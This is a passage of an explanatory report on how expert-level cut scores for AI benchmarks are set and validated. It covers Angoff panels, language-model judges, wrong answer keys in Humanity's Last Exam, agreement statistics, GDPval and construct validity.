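Other studies have found closer agreement between panels. Ho and colleagues describe a study of two medical exams in which four panels' average estimates for the questions correlated at 0.92 to 0.97, and another of nine teacher licensing exams in which pairs of panels with 14 to 23 judges set nearly the same cut scores. They suggest that giving judges data on question difficulty may explain some of the consistency in earlier work. The Malaysian panels were small, had no such data and were new to the task, as a first panel for an AI benchmark would probably be.

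Judges can also disagree with their own earlier ratings. In George, Haque and Oyebode's *Standard setting: Comparison of two methods* (2006), three psychiatrists rated the same 50 questions twice, six months apart. The correlations between their first and second ratings ranged from 0.59 to 0.74.

In *Insights into the Angoff method*, Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016) simulated 4,900 panels, with 5 to 80 judges and 5 to 80 questions, to see how many judges are enough. They gave each judge a random level of accuracy, strictness and influence over the others, and measured how far each panel's result was from a "true" cut score fixed in advance. For all but very short tests, precision improved little beyond 15 to 20 judges. Panels with a range of expertise did better than panels of experts alone.

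These results depend on the simulation's assumptions. The simulation included a true cut score, which most specialists doubt exists, and its judges' strictness averaged zero, so a larger panel was bound to get closer to that score. Real chemists might all share an exaggerated idea of what a chemist should know, in which case adding more of them wouldn't help. Mixed panels did well partly because Shulruf and colleagues assumed, from earlier studies, that experts are stricter than novices. The simulation gives a sensible minimum size for a panel whose judges don't share a bias, but organisers can't use it to check whether theirs do.

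### What discussion and data do to agreement

Kim, Kang and Park (2022), in *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, followed 14 doctors through five rounds of yes/no Angoff voting on the 320-question Korean medical licensing exam. After each round, the doctors discussed the results and saw what share of the 3,305 candidates would pass.

| Round | Average cut score | Standard error | Candidates passing |
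|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 217.4 | 4.5 | 88.2% |
| 2 | 206.6 | 2.2 | 93.0% |
| 3 | 200.4 | 1.2 | 94.6% |
| 4 | 199.6 | 1.1 | 94.8% |
| 5 | 198.7 | 0.9 | 95.1% |

The standard error fell by four-fifths, while the cut score fell by about 19 questions, or four times the original standard error. The number of candidates who would fail fell from about 390 to 160. The judges may have realised their first expectations were unrealistic. They may also have moved towards a pass rate that felt normal, since 96.6% had passed under the existing rule of 60% correct. The smaller standard error is consistent with both explanations.

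The same doctors also used Hofstee's method, which combines acceptable scores with acceptable failure rates. Their final Hofstee cut score was 204, against 198 with the Angoff method. Kim and colleagues point out that the difference is less than 2% of the questions, and consider both results acceptable. About 60 candidates would pass with the lower cut score and fail with the higher one. The difference is more than six times the final standard error, which measures only how much judges vary when they use a single method.

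Novakovic separated the effects of discussion and performance data in *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* (2008). Seven judges working at home rated two short tests for fitness instructors, then revised their ratings at two meetings. For the first test they only discussed the questions, but for the second they also saw the percentage of all candidates who had answered each question correctly. Novakovic compared the ratings with the results of candidates close to a pass mark derived from earlier data.

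Discussion alone didn't improve the correlation between the judges' estimates and the borderline candidates' results, which went from 0.23 to 0.19. With discussion and data, it rose from 0.60 to 0.79. But the data mainly improved how the judges ranked the questions by difficulty, and lowered the pass mark by just one. After both rounds, the judges still overestimated how borderline candidates would do. They expected 77% on the first test, where these candidates had averaged 66%, and 69% on the second, where they had averaged 63%.

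Judges may also trust data too much. Ho and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed judges performance data, some of it deliberately falsified. The judges changed their estimates substantially to match the data, including the false figures. An AI developer who supplies a panel's data therefore has considerable power over the result, so an independent group should collect the experts' answers and pass them to the judges.

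Judges can also agree because of group pressure. Cizek summarises research showing that discussion tends to push people further in the direction they already favoured, especially on subjective matters. A panel of chemists who all start out slightly strict could become stricter. Cizek recommends private ratings and carefully structured discussion. In Shulruf and colleagues' simulation, agreement within a panel explained only about 5% of the variation in how close the panel's cut score came to the true one.

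Practice can also bring judges into agreement. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, Yim and Shin (2020) had 16 nursing professors rate two practice papers for the Korean nursing exam. After the first round on the first paper, the ratings for 36 questions had a standard deviation above 20 points, compared with only three questions on the second paper. The professors had evidently come to share an idea of the minimally competent nurse, but their agreement alone doesn't establish that the idea was realistic.

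### Glass's objection and the replies

In 1978, the educational statistician Gene Glass wrote that every attempt to set a standard was either "blatantly arbitrary" or derived from arbitrary premises. Competence increases gradually, he argued, and nothing in people's performance marks the point where it becomes sufficient. On this view, a panel invents the boundary, and the averages and standard errors only make it look scientific.

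The differences between methods strengthen the objection. Tavakol and colleagues report the argument that if two methods give different cut scores and nobody can explain why one is preferable, there is no reason to accept either result. In the Malaysian study, Panel B could have justified 56% or 66% for the same questions, depending on the method it chose.

James Popham and James Block replied in the same year that a judgement can be arbitrary without being capricious. For example, a town can have good reasons for setting a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour rather than 20 or 120, even though no fact about roads makes 50 correct and 52 wrong. Similarly, a panel that knows the field, follows its rules and looks at real results can rule out most of the possible cut scores. The psychometrician Robert Brennan argued that there is little reason to expect different methods to converge, and others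 have pointed out that judges perform different tasks under different methods.

The reply answers the charge that any number would do, but it leaves a range of reasonable cut scores, and the studies above suggest that the range is often wide. This matters when a model's score falls inside the range. If competent panels might choose anything from 60 to 76 on the chemistry test, a model that scored 95 is above the borderline whichever number they choose, and a model that scored 40 is below it. Glass's objection holds for a model that scored 70, because a competent panel could have set the cut score on either side of 70.

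Licensing boards can defend an arbitrary cut score by saying they have to draw a line somewhere, because each candidate must either receive a licence or not. Michael Kane, whom Cizek quotes on this point, advises organisers to ask first whether they need a passing score at all. An AI laboratory deciding whether to add safeguards also needs one, because it must either add them or not. A company announcing a new model could publish the model's score alongside the distribution of experts' scores and leave out the "expert-level" label, so it can't defend an arbitrary cut score as necessary.

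### The "fundamentally flawed" verdict

The most prominent dispute concerned the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the American school survey. Its organisers had used a modified Angoff method to define its basic, proficient and advanced levels. In 1993, Lorrie Shepard, Robert Glaser, Robert Linn and George Bohrnstedt evaluated the levels for the National Academy of Education. They called the Angoff procedure "fundamentally flawed" and recommended that the survey stop using any method based on judging individual questions.

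They had two main objections. The first was that judges may be unable to form a stable picture of a borderline pupil and keep it in mind through a long series of estimates. The second was that rating questions one at a time prevents judges from forming an integrated idea of proficiency, because reading well involves more than answering a certain number of separate questions. The National Research Council later came to the same conclusion about the method.

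Defenders answered that critics had no better method to offer. Tavakol and colleagues quote the view that no other method seemed as easy to use, as technically sound and as well researched. Cizek wrote in 1996 that the critics' hypotheses about judges had received little empirical attention. The National Research Council itself later used the Bookmark method for its literacy levels, even though that method also requires judges to predict how borderline people will do on individual questions.

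The evidence since then supports a weaker version of the criticism. Judges are poor at predicting borderline performance without data, as Impara and Plake found, but the task isn't impossible. Panels can usually tell harder questions from easier ones to some extent, and they improve when they see real results. They are less reliable at choosing the level of the cut score, which is a problem because the method is meant to set that level. The argument that no alternative is better also depends on the setting. It is reasonable for an exam with thousands of unknown candidates, but a benchmark developer who can recruit experts can test them directly instead.

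In 2017, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a new official evaluation of the levels in reading and mathematics, which was more favourable to the original organisers. The committee found their procedures well documented and in line with what specialists knew at the time. It was less satisfied with the meaning of the levels, and recommended checking whether the questions, level descriptions and cut scores still matched one another.

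### Procedural, internal and external evidence

Kane's answer to such disputes was to ask what evidence supports a particular cut score. He distinguished three kinds.

Procedural evidence shows that the organisers chose a suitable method, selected and trained qualified judges, and followed their own rules. Organisers often collect some of this evidence by giving the judges a questionnaire. The nursing professors in Yim and Shin's study rated their confidence in the panel's cut score at 4.56 out of 5, and all of them thought the method was suitable for the national exam. Yet their cut scores of 74.4% and 76.8% were far above the official 60%. A satisfied panel is a good sign that the procedure went smoothly, but it doesn't rule out that the judges were too strict.

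Internal evidence concerns consistency and includes the standard error, the agreement between judges, the consistency of each judge's ratings, and the result of repeating the exercise with another panel. The Malaysian panels did well on agreement between judges and badly on replication. A report that gives only the agreement between judges may be leaving out the more important of the two.

External evidence comes from comparing the cut score with something outside the panel's ratings, such as the result of another method, an independent measure of competence or employers' opinions. A second method is a fairly weak check when the same people use both methods, as they did in Korea. *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments* (Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues, 2017) notes that external evidence is difficult to collect, so most arguments for a cut score rely heavily on internal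 evidence.

The chemistry test shows why all three matter. Suppose the organisers chose experienced supervisors, trained them well and kept complete records. The procedural evidence would be good, and a standard error of 2.4 would be tolerable for five judges. But the only external evidence is that three of the five chemists with doctorates failed. The next step would be to test more chemists, since extra judges would only make the panel's average more precise.

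### Language models as judges

Human judges are expensive, so Kassab and colleagues in Dubai tried language models. They gave five models the same material as the ten faculty members: 120 four-option questions with answers, the students' past grades, and a presentation on the Angoff method. Each model estimated how many minimally competent students would answer each question correctly. The models came from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic. The paper names two of them inconsistently, calling one both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and the other both MedGemma and Med-PaLM 2.

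The models' average cut score was 68.9%, close to the faculty's 69.1%. The models agreed with each other more than the faculty did, with individual cut scores from 66.2% to 72.2% and a standard error of 1.3 points. The models' estimates correlated at 0.55 with the share of students who answered each question correctly, compared with 0.44 for the faculty's.

Kassab and colleagues also report that the two cut scores put all 73 students in the same category, with 52 passing. This adds little to the comparison of averages. After an adjustment for measurement error, the cut scores were 64.67% and 64.48%, or 77.6 and 77.4 questions out of 120. No student can score between those two numbers, so the two cut scores had to agree on every student. The closeness of the averages may also be partly due to luck. The faculty panel's standard error was 2.3, so a different panel of ten lecturers could easily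 have ended up four points away from the models.

The models' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The standard error formula treats them as five independent judges, but they were trained on much of the same text and received the same grades and instructions. If all five set the cut score ten points too high, their standard error would still be 1.3. Kassab and colleagues acknowledge that the consistency may come from similarities between the models, and that each model was run only once. They recommend using models to assist human judges and don't support using them independently in high-stakes exams.

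Setting an expert-level cut score for AI would be a harder test for a judging model. Published material contains many questions like those in a second-year medical exam, along with discussions of what students find difficult. Few people have ever attempted the questions in a frontier benchmark, so a model has much less evidence for predicting how a borderline expert would do. It might instead rely on how hard the question is for models. The cut score would then change whenever the organisers replaced the judging model with a better one, even if human experts performed the same.

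Using models as judges also creates a conflict of interest, because a developer could try several and report the cut score that its own product passes. Even an honest developer would have trouble showing that a model's estimate was fair when a related model was about to be scored on the same test.

Models shouldn't have a vote on such panels for now. They could still help before the meeting, for example by flagging questions with ambiguous wording or ratings that look like typing errors. Organisers could also test whether models should have a larger role. They would ask models and human judges to predict how borderline experts scored on unpublished questions the experts had already answered, then compare both sets of predictions with the actual scores. If the models predicted the scores better than the judges did on several sets of questions, including very hard ones, a human panel could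 reasonably use the models' estimates as data.

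## When experts disagree about the right answer

The five judges on the chemistry panel disagreed about how many questions a borderline chemist would get right, but they could still agree on the correct answers. Moving the cut score from 69 to 72 turns the model's 70 from a pass into a fail without changing its score. If experts also disagree about which answers are correct, the dispute affects the scores themselves. If the answer key lists the wrong product for a reaction, models and chemists lose a mark for naming the right one. Adding judges makes the cut score more precise but doesn't correct the key.

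### The ceiling on scores

If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, a test taker who is always right scores about 85%. More generally, the score S is:

S = (1 − e)a + em

Here e is the share of questions with a wrong key, a is the test taker's accuracy on the other questions, and m is how often the test taker gives the same wrong answer as the key. Someone who is always right has a = 1 and m = 0, so their score is 1 − e.

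Suppose a model scores 92% on this test. Answering every sound question correctly would earn it only 85%, so it must also match the key on nearly half of the faulty questions, which make up the other 15%. This is very unlikely to happen by chance on open-ended questions. The model may have seen the key in its training data, or it may have learned the same mistakes from the same sources as the question writers. Or the auditors may have overestimated the errors, so they should check their work before accusing anyone. In any case, the last seven points aren't evidence of expertise.

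A faulty key also makes an Angoff cut score too high, because judges estimate how often a borderline performer will give the correct answer. If errors affect 15% of the chemistry questions at random, a borderline chemist who answers 69% of the questions correctly will score about 59%. The cut score would still be 69%, so a model that scored 62% would fail despite being better than the borderline chemist.

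### Auditing Humanity's Last Exam

A team from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models got wrong.

That rule tends to raise the share of questions with a wrong key. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models can answer 80% of the others. Out of 100 submissions, the rule removes 76 of the 95 sound questions and keeps 19. It also keeps all five faulty ones, since a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. Five of the remaining 24 questions, or 21%, have a wrong key. Reviewers had little chance to catch wrong keys. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*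 reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* says that the organisers removed errors found through a public bug bounty before they finalised the set in April 2025.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used one of its agents and independent experts to compare each answer with published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) gives the results as about 50% supported, 20% open to interpretation and 30% contradicted. FutureHouse's own figure for contradicted answers was 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points. A conflict with a published paper is good reason to doubt an answer, though the paper may be wrong instead.

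The organisers then ran their own check and found a rate of 18%, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a LessWrong post about the audit. The post calls this an error rate for the benchmark, but the passage it quotes from the revised paper describes it as a disagreement rate on a health-focused subset. That rate rises to 25% under a looser rule for counting disagreement. The two audits therefore covered different questions and defined errors differently.

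The share of answers counted as disputed can depend heavily on how many reviewers must object. Suppose three reviewers check an answer key with no errors, and each independently objects to 10% of the answers. About 27% of the answers will draw at least one objection, but only about 3% will draw two or more.

Physics has similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one, on metal fatigue, depended on an assumed maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong.

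### Correcting the key

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the whole benchmark. Outside experts checked each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times, and an internal team made the final decision. If a question seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections. In the end, 668 questions were approved unchanged, 1,143 were revised and 689 remained uncertain.

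One of the faulty questions was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the draft is accepted if both models are the same. The answer key originally gave "less than always", because the chip may use different computing routines that produce slightly different numbers. The answer was revised to "always", which is correct in theory.

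The table shows how the corrections changed the scores of four models on the text-only questions.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Corrected questions only, before | Corrected questions only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

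The last two columns leave out questions where only the explanation changed, since explanations don't affect the score. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the corrected questions and 10 points overall, so the corrected questions must make up about 26% of the text-only set. The other models' gains give the same figure. Some of those corrections only fixed notation, so Zhai and colleagues probably found wrong answers for at most 26% of the text-only questions.

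The corrections raised every score but didn't change the order of the models. A faulty answer key can therefore be good enough for ranking models but unsuitable for an expert-level claim, which depends on how far a score is from a fixed point.

Using models to find errors in an answer key introduces a bias, because reviewers will notice a wrong answer that most models contradict, but nobody rechecks one that the models also give. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes such a check on statistics exams, which flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. It found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam, but it would have missed any error that most models shared. Zhai's team also included members of Alibaba's Qwen group, which develops models tested on the benchmark.

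A fairer check is to have experts answer the questions without seeing the answer key. In *HEART-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about fictional characters' decisions, three experts did this for 176 questions. All three chose the keyed answer on 157, and two did on the other 19. A fourth expert reviewed those 19 and kept the keyed answer for each.

Zhai and colleagues' corrected scores cover only models released by early 2026. Artificial Analysis, which uses the original answer key, ranks Claude Fable 5 first on *Humanity's Last Exam* at 55.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. If 18% of all the keyed answers are wrong and Claude Fable 5 never gives one of those wrong answers, its accuracy on the remaining questions is 55.5/0.82, or 68%. If 26% are wrong, it is 75%. Scale Labs says that high accuracy on the benchmark would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions.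 Under these assumptions, an expert who answered every question correctly would score only 74% to 82%, so the cut score for "high" accuracy has to be lower than it would be on a test with no wrong keys.

Artificial Analysis now uses a newer benchmark, HLE-Diamond, in its main index. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on it in November 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, according to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

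### Agreement beyond chance

Two people can agree often without sharing any expertise. Cohen's kappa, usually written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected if each person gave each answer as often as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

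Suppose two chemists each read the same 100 lab reports and agree on whether to accept 84 of them. If each accepts half the reports, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.68. If each accepts 90 reports, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is then only 0.11, because two chemists who accept nearly everything would agree on most reports by chance.

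Kappa can mislead when almost every answer is the same. In a quality check for *MisleadQA* (2026), both reviewers approved 149 of 150 items on every criterion. If one reviewer approved all 150 and the other rejected one, the observed and expected agreement would both be 99.3% and kappa would be zero. A nearly unanimous check would then appear no better than chance, so *MisleadQA* reports plain agreement.

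### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

Many professional tasks have no answer key. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals judge finished work. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or designing a factory layout. The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience, with an average of 14. The main results use 220 of the tasks.

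For each task, a grader from the same occupation receives the instructions and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one by a professional and the others by models, and ranks them. Ranking takes over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts from each model and had three people grade each one, which gives nine comparisons per model for each task. The blinding wasn't perfect, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

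Patwardhan and colleagues scored each grader's verdict as 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost. They measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores, and the average was 70.8%. They argued that kappa was less applicable because the scores are ordered, although a weighted version of kappa exists for ordered scores. Graders who chose at random would agree at least 50% of the time on this measure, so weighted kappa would be at most about 0.42. For a weak model that wins only one comparison in eight, graders choosing at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. This may partly explain why the graders agreed most about the weakest models.

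OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, only five points less often than human graders agreed with each other. If chance agreement is 50%, however, kappa is 0.31 for the automated grader and 0.42 for humans. The automated grader also agreed less with people when it judged OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for human graders.

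The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Models have improved a lot since then, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't reported a GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards".

A preference rate doesn't establish that a model meets an industry standard. If we ignore ties, a rate of 50% means that graders prefer the model's work to a professional's single sample for each task half the time. A competent professional could easily score below that. Suppose everyone's work varies in quality between tasks by the same standard deviation, and a borderline professional's average is one standard deviation below that of the people who supplied the samples. The difference between two pieces of work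 has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so the borderline professional wins about 24% of comparisons. A model that won 35% would be above the borderline despite losing most comparisons.

A model can also reach 50% by doing brilliant work on half of the tasks and unusable work on the rest, a record that would get a human professional fired. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the work that GPT-5 had lost with, they rated it acceptable but weaker than the human's about half of the time, bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and better than the human's 23% of the time. These ratings are closer to what is needed to set a cut score, because they measure whether the work is good enough to use. OpenAI could set the cut score by asking borderline professionals to do the same tasks and including their work in the comparisons.

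### Judging research proposals

Experts disagree even more about work whose value nobody can check yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a different benchmark from *TasteVal*, tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

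Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals if one researcher had strong confidence in both scores and the scores were at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear. For each of the 92 remaining pairs, they treated the confident researcher's preference as the correct answer. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers.

Claude Fable 5 did best, matching 60% of these answers, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The human figure is the rate at which researchers outside the discussion agreed with the answer key, not a score from researchers who took the test. For most pairs, Baig and colleagues had to estimate this rate by combining scores from two people. When the four most common proposals were excluded, human agreement fell to about 70% and Fable 5's score rose to 62%, which narrowed the gap from 17 points to eight.

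Even a perfect judge of what researchers generally prefer wouldn't score 100%. The majority view among the outside researchers matched the key on 63 pairs and differed on 16, so a model that always sided with the majority would score about 80% on those pairs. To do better, it would have to learn the individual tastes of the people who wrote the key, especially the one who supplied 38 answers.

A newer model didn't necessarily do better. Claude Opus 5, which came out about six weeks after Fable 5, scored 51%. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences in this range mean little. The scores alone don't show whether Opus 5 is no better than Fable 5 at judging research or has reasonable preferences that these ten researchers don't share.

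A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* objected that researchers couldn't form a considered opinion of each proposal in about ten minutes, including discussion. More time would probably have prevented some disagreements. Baig and colleagues used a model to classify 129 disagreements, and attributed 17% to misreading, 9% to ignorance of earlier work and 6% to confusing text. But careful reading won't resolve the 23% in which researchers had different expectations about matters such as whether a technique would generalise, or the 21% in which they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality.

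### One expert, a vote or a discussion

Having one expert write the answer key costs the least, but if experts are right 80% of the time, a fifth of the answers will be wrong. If experts make mistakes independently, a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time, and a vote of five is right 94% of the time. Voting makes the key less accurate when most experts share a misconception. On a question that only 40% of experts would answer correctly, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. This is a danger for frontier questions, where one specialist may know about a result that the others haven't read.

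Discussion gives that specialist a chance to explain. In the *TASTE* study, researchers' confident judgements before discussion matched those of outside colleagues 59% of the time. Averaging them with a partner's scores gave 57%. Confident judgements after discussion reached 68%, though this figure comes from only 58 comparisons, so its standard error is at least six points. But when Baig and colleagues included judgements made with weak or medium confidence, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after it.

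For factual questions, it is probably best to combine the methods. Several experts answer without seeing the key, as GPQA's checkers did, and then discuss only the questions they answered differently. If they still disagree, the organisers can remove the question or keep it in a separate group, as Zhai and colleagues did with their 689 uncertain ones. For questions of taste or priorities, it makes more sense to publish how the experts voted. If seven out of ten prefer one proposal, marking a model wrong for choosing the other would hide that three experts made the same choice.

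## Whether reaching the cut score shows expertise

Suppose every answer in the chemistry panel's key is right, a second panel has confirmed the cut score of 69, and a new model scores 75. A laboratory that hires a chemist with that score can usually expect someone who also keeps proper records, notices when a result looks wrong and knows when to ask for help, because the chemist picked up those habits while learning chemistry. The model may lack these habits, so the laboratory needs other evidence of them.

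### Kane's chain of inferences

In a 2013 paper summarised by Peh and colleagues, Michael Kane treats a claim about a test taker as an argument with several steps. Scoring turns what the person did into a score. Generalisation goes from that score to how the person would do on other tasks of the same kind, and extrapolation goes from those tasks to real work. The last step is a decision, such as granting a licence. Each step needs its own evidence, and strong evidence for one doesn't make up for weak evidence for another.

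Scoring a chemist's answer sheet is simple, but a model writes text, and a program has to find the answer in it. Relabelling the options from A–D to 1–4 would hardly change a chemist's score, whereas the layout of a question can greatly affect a model's. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of research on giving psychological tests to language models, Lin (2027) reports that extra spaces, different punctuation or a new order of worked examples can change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The studies behind that figure date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may vary less, but testers can only find out by trying several layouts.

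Generalisation is difficult even with people. According to Peh and colleagues, the most important finding about practical exams is that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get. The usual remedy is a longer test. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test k times as long:

ρₖ = kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of the original test, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than error. If one laboratory task has a reliability of 0.2, examiners need 16 tasks to reach 0.8. Testers can easily give a model 16 tasks, or 1,600. But the formula assumes that the extra tasks are of the same kind, so a longer test gives a more precise score without covering more of the job.

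Researchers have long studied extrapolation for human test-takers. Work-sample tests, in which candidates do a piece of the job, are among the better predictors of job performance, though estimates of how well they predict it vary. Much less is known about models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a model that scores 95% on medical questions from textbooks. Information in a clinic is messier and often ambiguous, so the score is useful there only if it predicts how well the model performs on such cases.

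Hiring a person also differs from approving a model. A laboratory can put a new chemist on probation, whereas a company that approves a model may put thousands of copies to work, all with the same weakness. A model's total score can hide a critical mistake, as a person's can. In one medical school's data, many students with high overall marks had missed steps essential to patient safety. Findings like this support the rule in some licensing exams of failing anyone who makes a critical error, whatever their other marks.

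### Missing skills and unearned marks

The psychologist Samuel Messick described two main threats to construct validity. One is construct under-representation, in which a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab gives as examples a "reasoning" benchmark that contains only arithmetic word problems, and a coding benchmark that tests short Python functions but not debugging, system design or code review.

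Suppose 40% of a chemist's job is applying known chemistry and 60% is planning experiments and working out why they failed. Suppose also that a model can do 90% of the first kind of work and 30% of the second. If the test covers only known chemistry, the model scores 90%, but it would succeed at only 54% of the whole job. Adding more questions about known chemistry wouldn't reveal the difference.

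Messick's other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores depend on something other than the construct. He called it construct-irrelevant easiness when it makes questions easier for test takers who lack the skill. With models, a common cause is that the questions were in the training data. Suppose a model has seen 30 of the 100 chemistry questions and gets them all right, but answers only 60% of the others correctly. It scores 72 and passes, although it would score about 60 on a new test.

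Consistent results don't rule this out. In another example from Stanford AIMS Lab, a coding benchmark takes its tasks from a popular tutorial site, and models trained on that site score highest. The rankings barely change when someone repeats the test, because the models reproduce the same memorized solutions each time.

Answer options can also contain clues, for instance if the right answer tends to be longer or more carefully worded than the wrong ones. Suppose a model knows 60 of the 100 answers and guesses the rest. With four options per question, guessing adds 10 marks, for a total of 70. If clues in the style of the options let the model rule out two wrong ones every time, guessing adds 20 marks, for a total of 80. Testers can check for this by showing the model the options without the question. A score well above 25% would suggest clues or memorised questions.

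People also benefit from past papers and badly written answer options. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares training a model towards a benchmark with teaching a pupil to the SAT, an American university admissions test. But a pupil sees a limited number of past questions, while a model may have read most of what people have posted about a test.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

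*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often benchmark builders address these threats. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened them down to 522. From these, 29 specialists chose 445 and recorded the builders' aims, tasks, scoring methods and claims for each benchmark.

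| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned abilities whose meaning specialists dispute, such as harmlessness. Only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. For expert-level claims, the most important omissions are human baselines and realistic comparisons, because a developer can't easily justify the label without them.

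Reusing a human exam can also mislead, and Bean and colleagues give the AIME, an American mathematics competition, as an example. It doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on those problems won't predict how it does with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Benchmarks can also understate a model's ability. About a fifth of benchmarks required answers in a structured format, such as JSON, so a model could give the right answer and lose the mark for its layout.

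In the review, two specialists assessed the same 46 papers, and their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.52, on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa. The review also stops at 2024, before the release of Humanity's Last Exam and GDPval. Its percentages are still a fair guide to what researchers in the field thought they needed to report.

### Abilities that go together in people

A licensing exam can test only a few skills because people who have those skills usually have the untested ones too. Suppose that chemists' exam scores correlate with their laboratory skill at 0.7, and both follow a normal distribution. If a chemist's exam score is two standard deviations above average, the best estimate of their laboratory skill is 1.4 standard deviations above average. If a laboratory requires skill at least 0.5 standard deviations above average, there is about a 90% chance that this chemist is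 good enough. With a correlation of 0.2, the chance would be only 46%.

Neither percentage applies to a model, because the correlation describes chemists. Chemists become good at exams by spending years in lectures and laboratories, which develop both skills, whereas a model can learn to pass the exam from text alone.

Lin argues that a test validated on people isn't necessarily valid for a model just because the model can give plausible answers. The review is mainly about traits such as personality, where the problem is especially bad. A model may agree both that it is an extrovert and that it is an introvert. Chemistry questions are less of a problem because their correct answers are the same for people and models. How the model finds those answers makes little difference if an employer only needs answers to questions like those on the test, but it matters if the employer relies on the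 score to predict something the test didn't cover.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But this correlation reflects how models rank against each other, and it can be high even if every model scores low on one of the benchmarks. Suppose five models score 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95 on an exam, and 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 on planning experiments. The correlation is perfect, yet the best model is worse at planning than a chemist who scored 60 on the exam and 50 on planning.

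In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined why scores on different benchmarks correlate. Psychologists often explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities, or factors. When researchers apply the same statistics to language models, they tend to find one dominant factor that mostly reflects the models' size. Similarly, in a study of children aged 5 to 15, reading scores would correlate with running speed because older children are better at both.

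Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.85 with each other and 0.9 with model size. Among models of the same size, the correlation between the benchmarks would be:

(0.85 − 0.9²)/(1 − 0.9²) = 0.21

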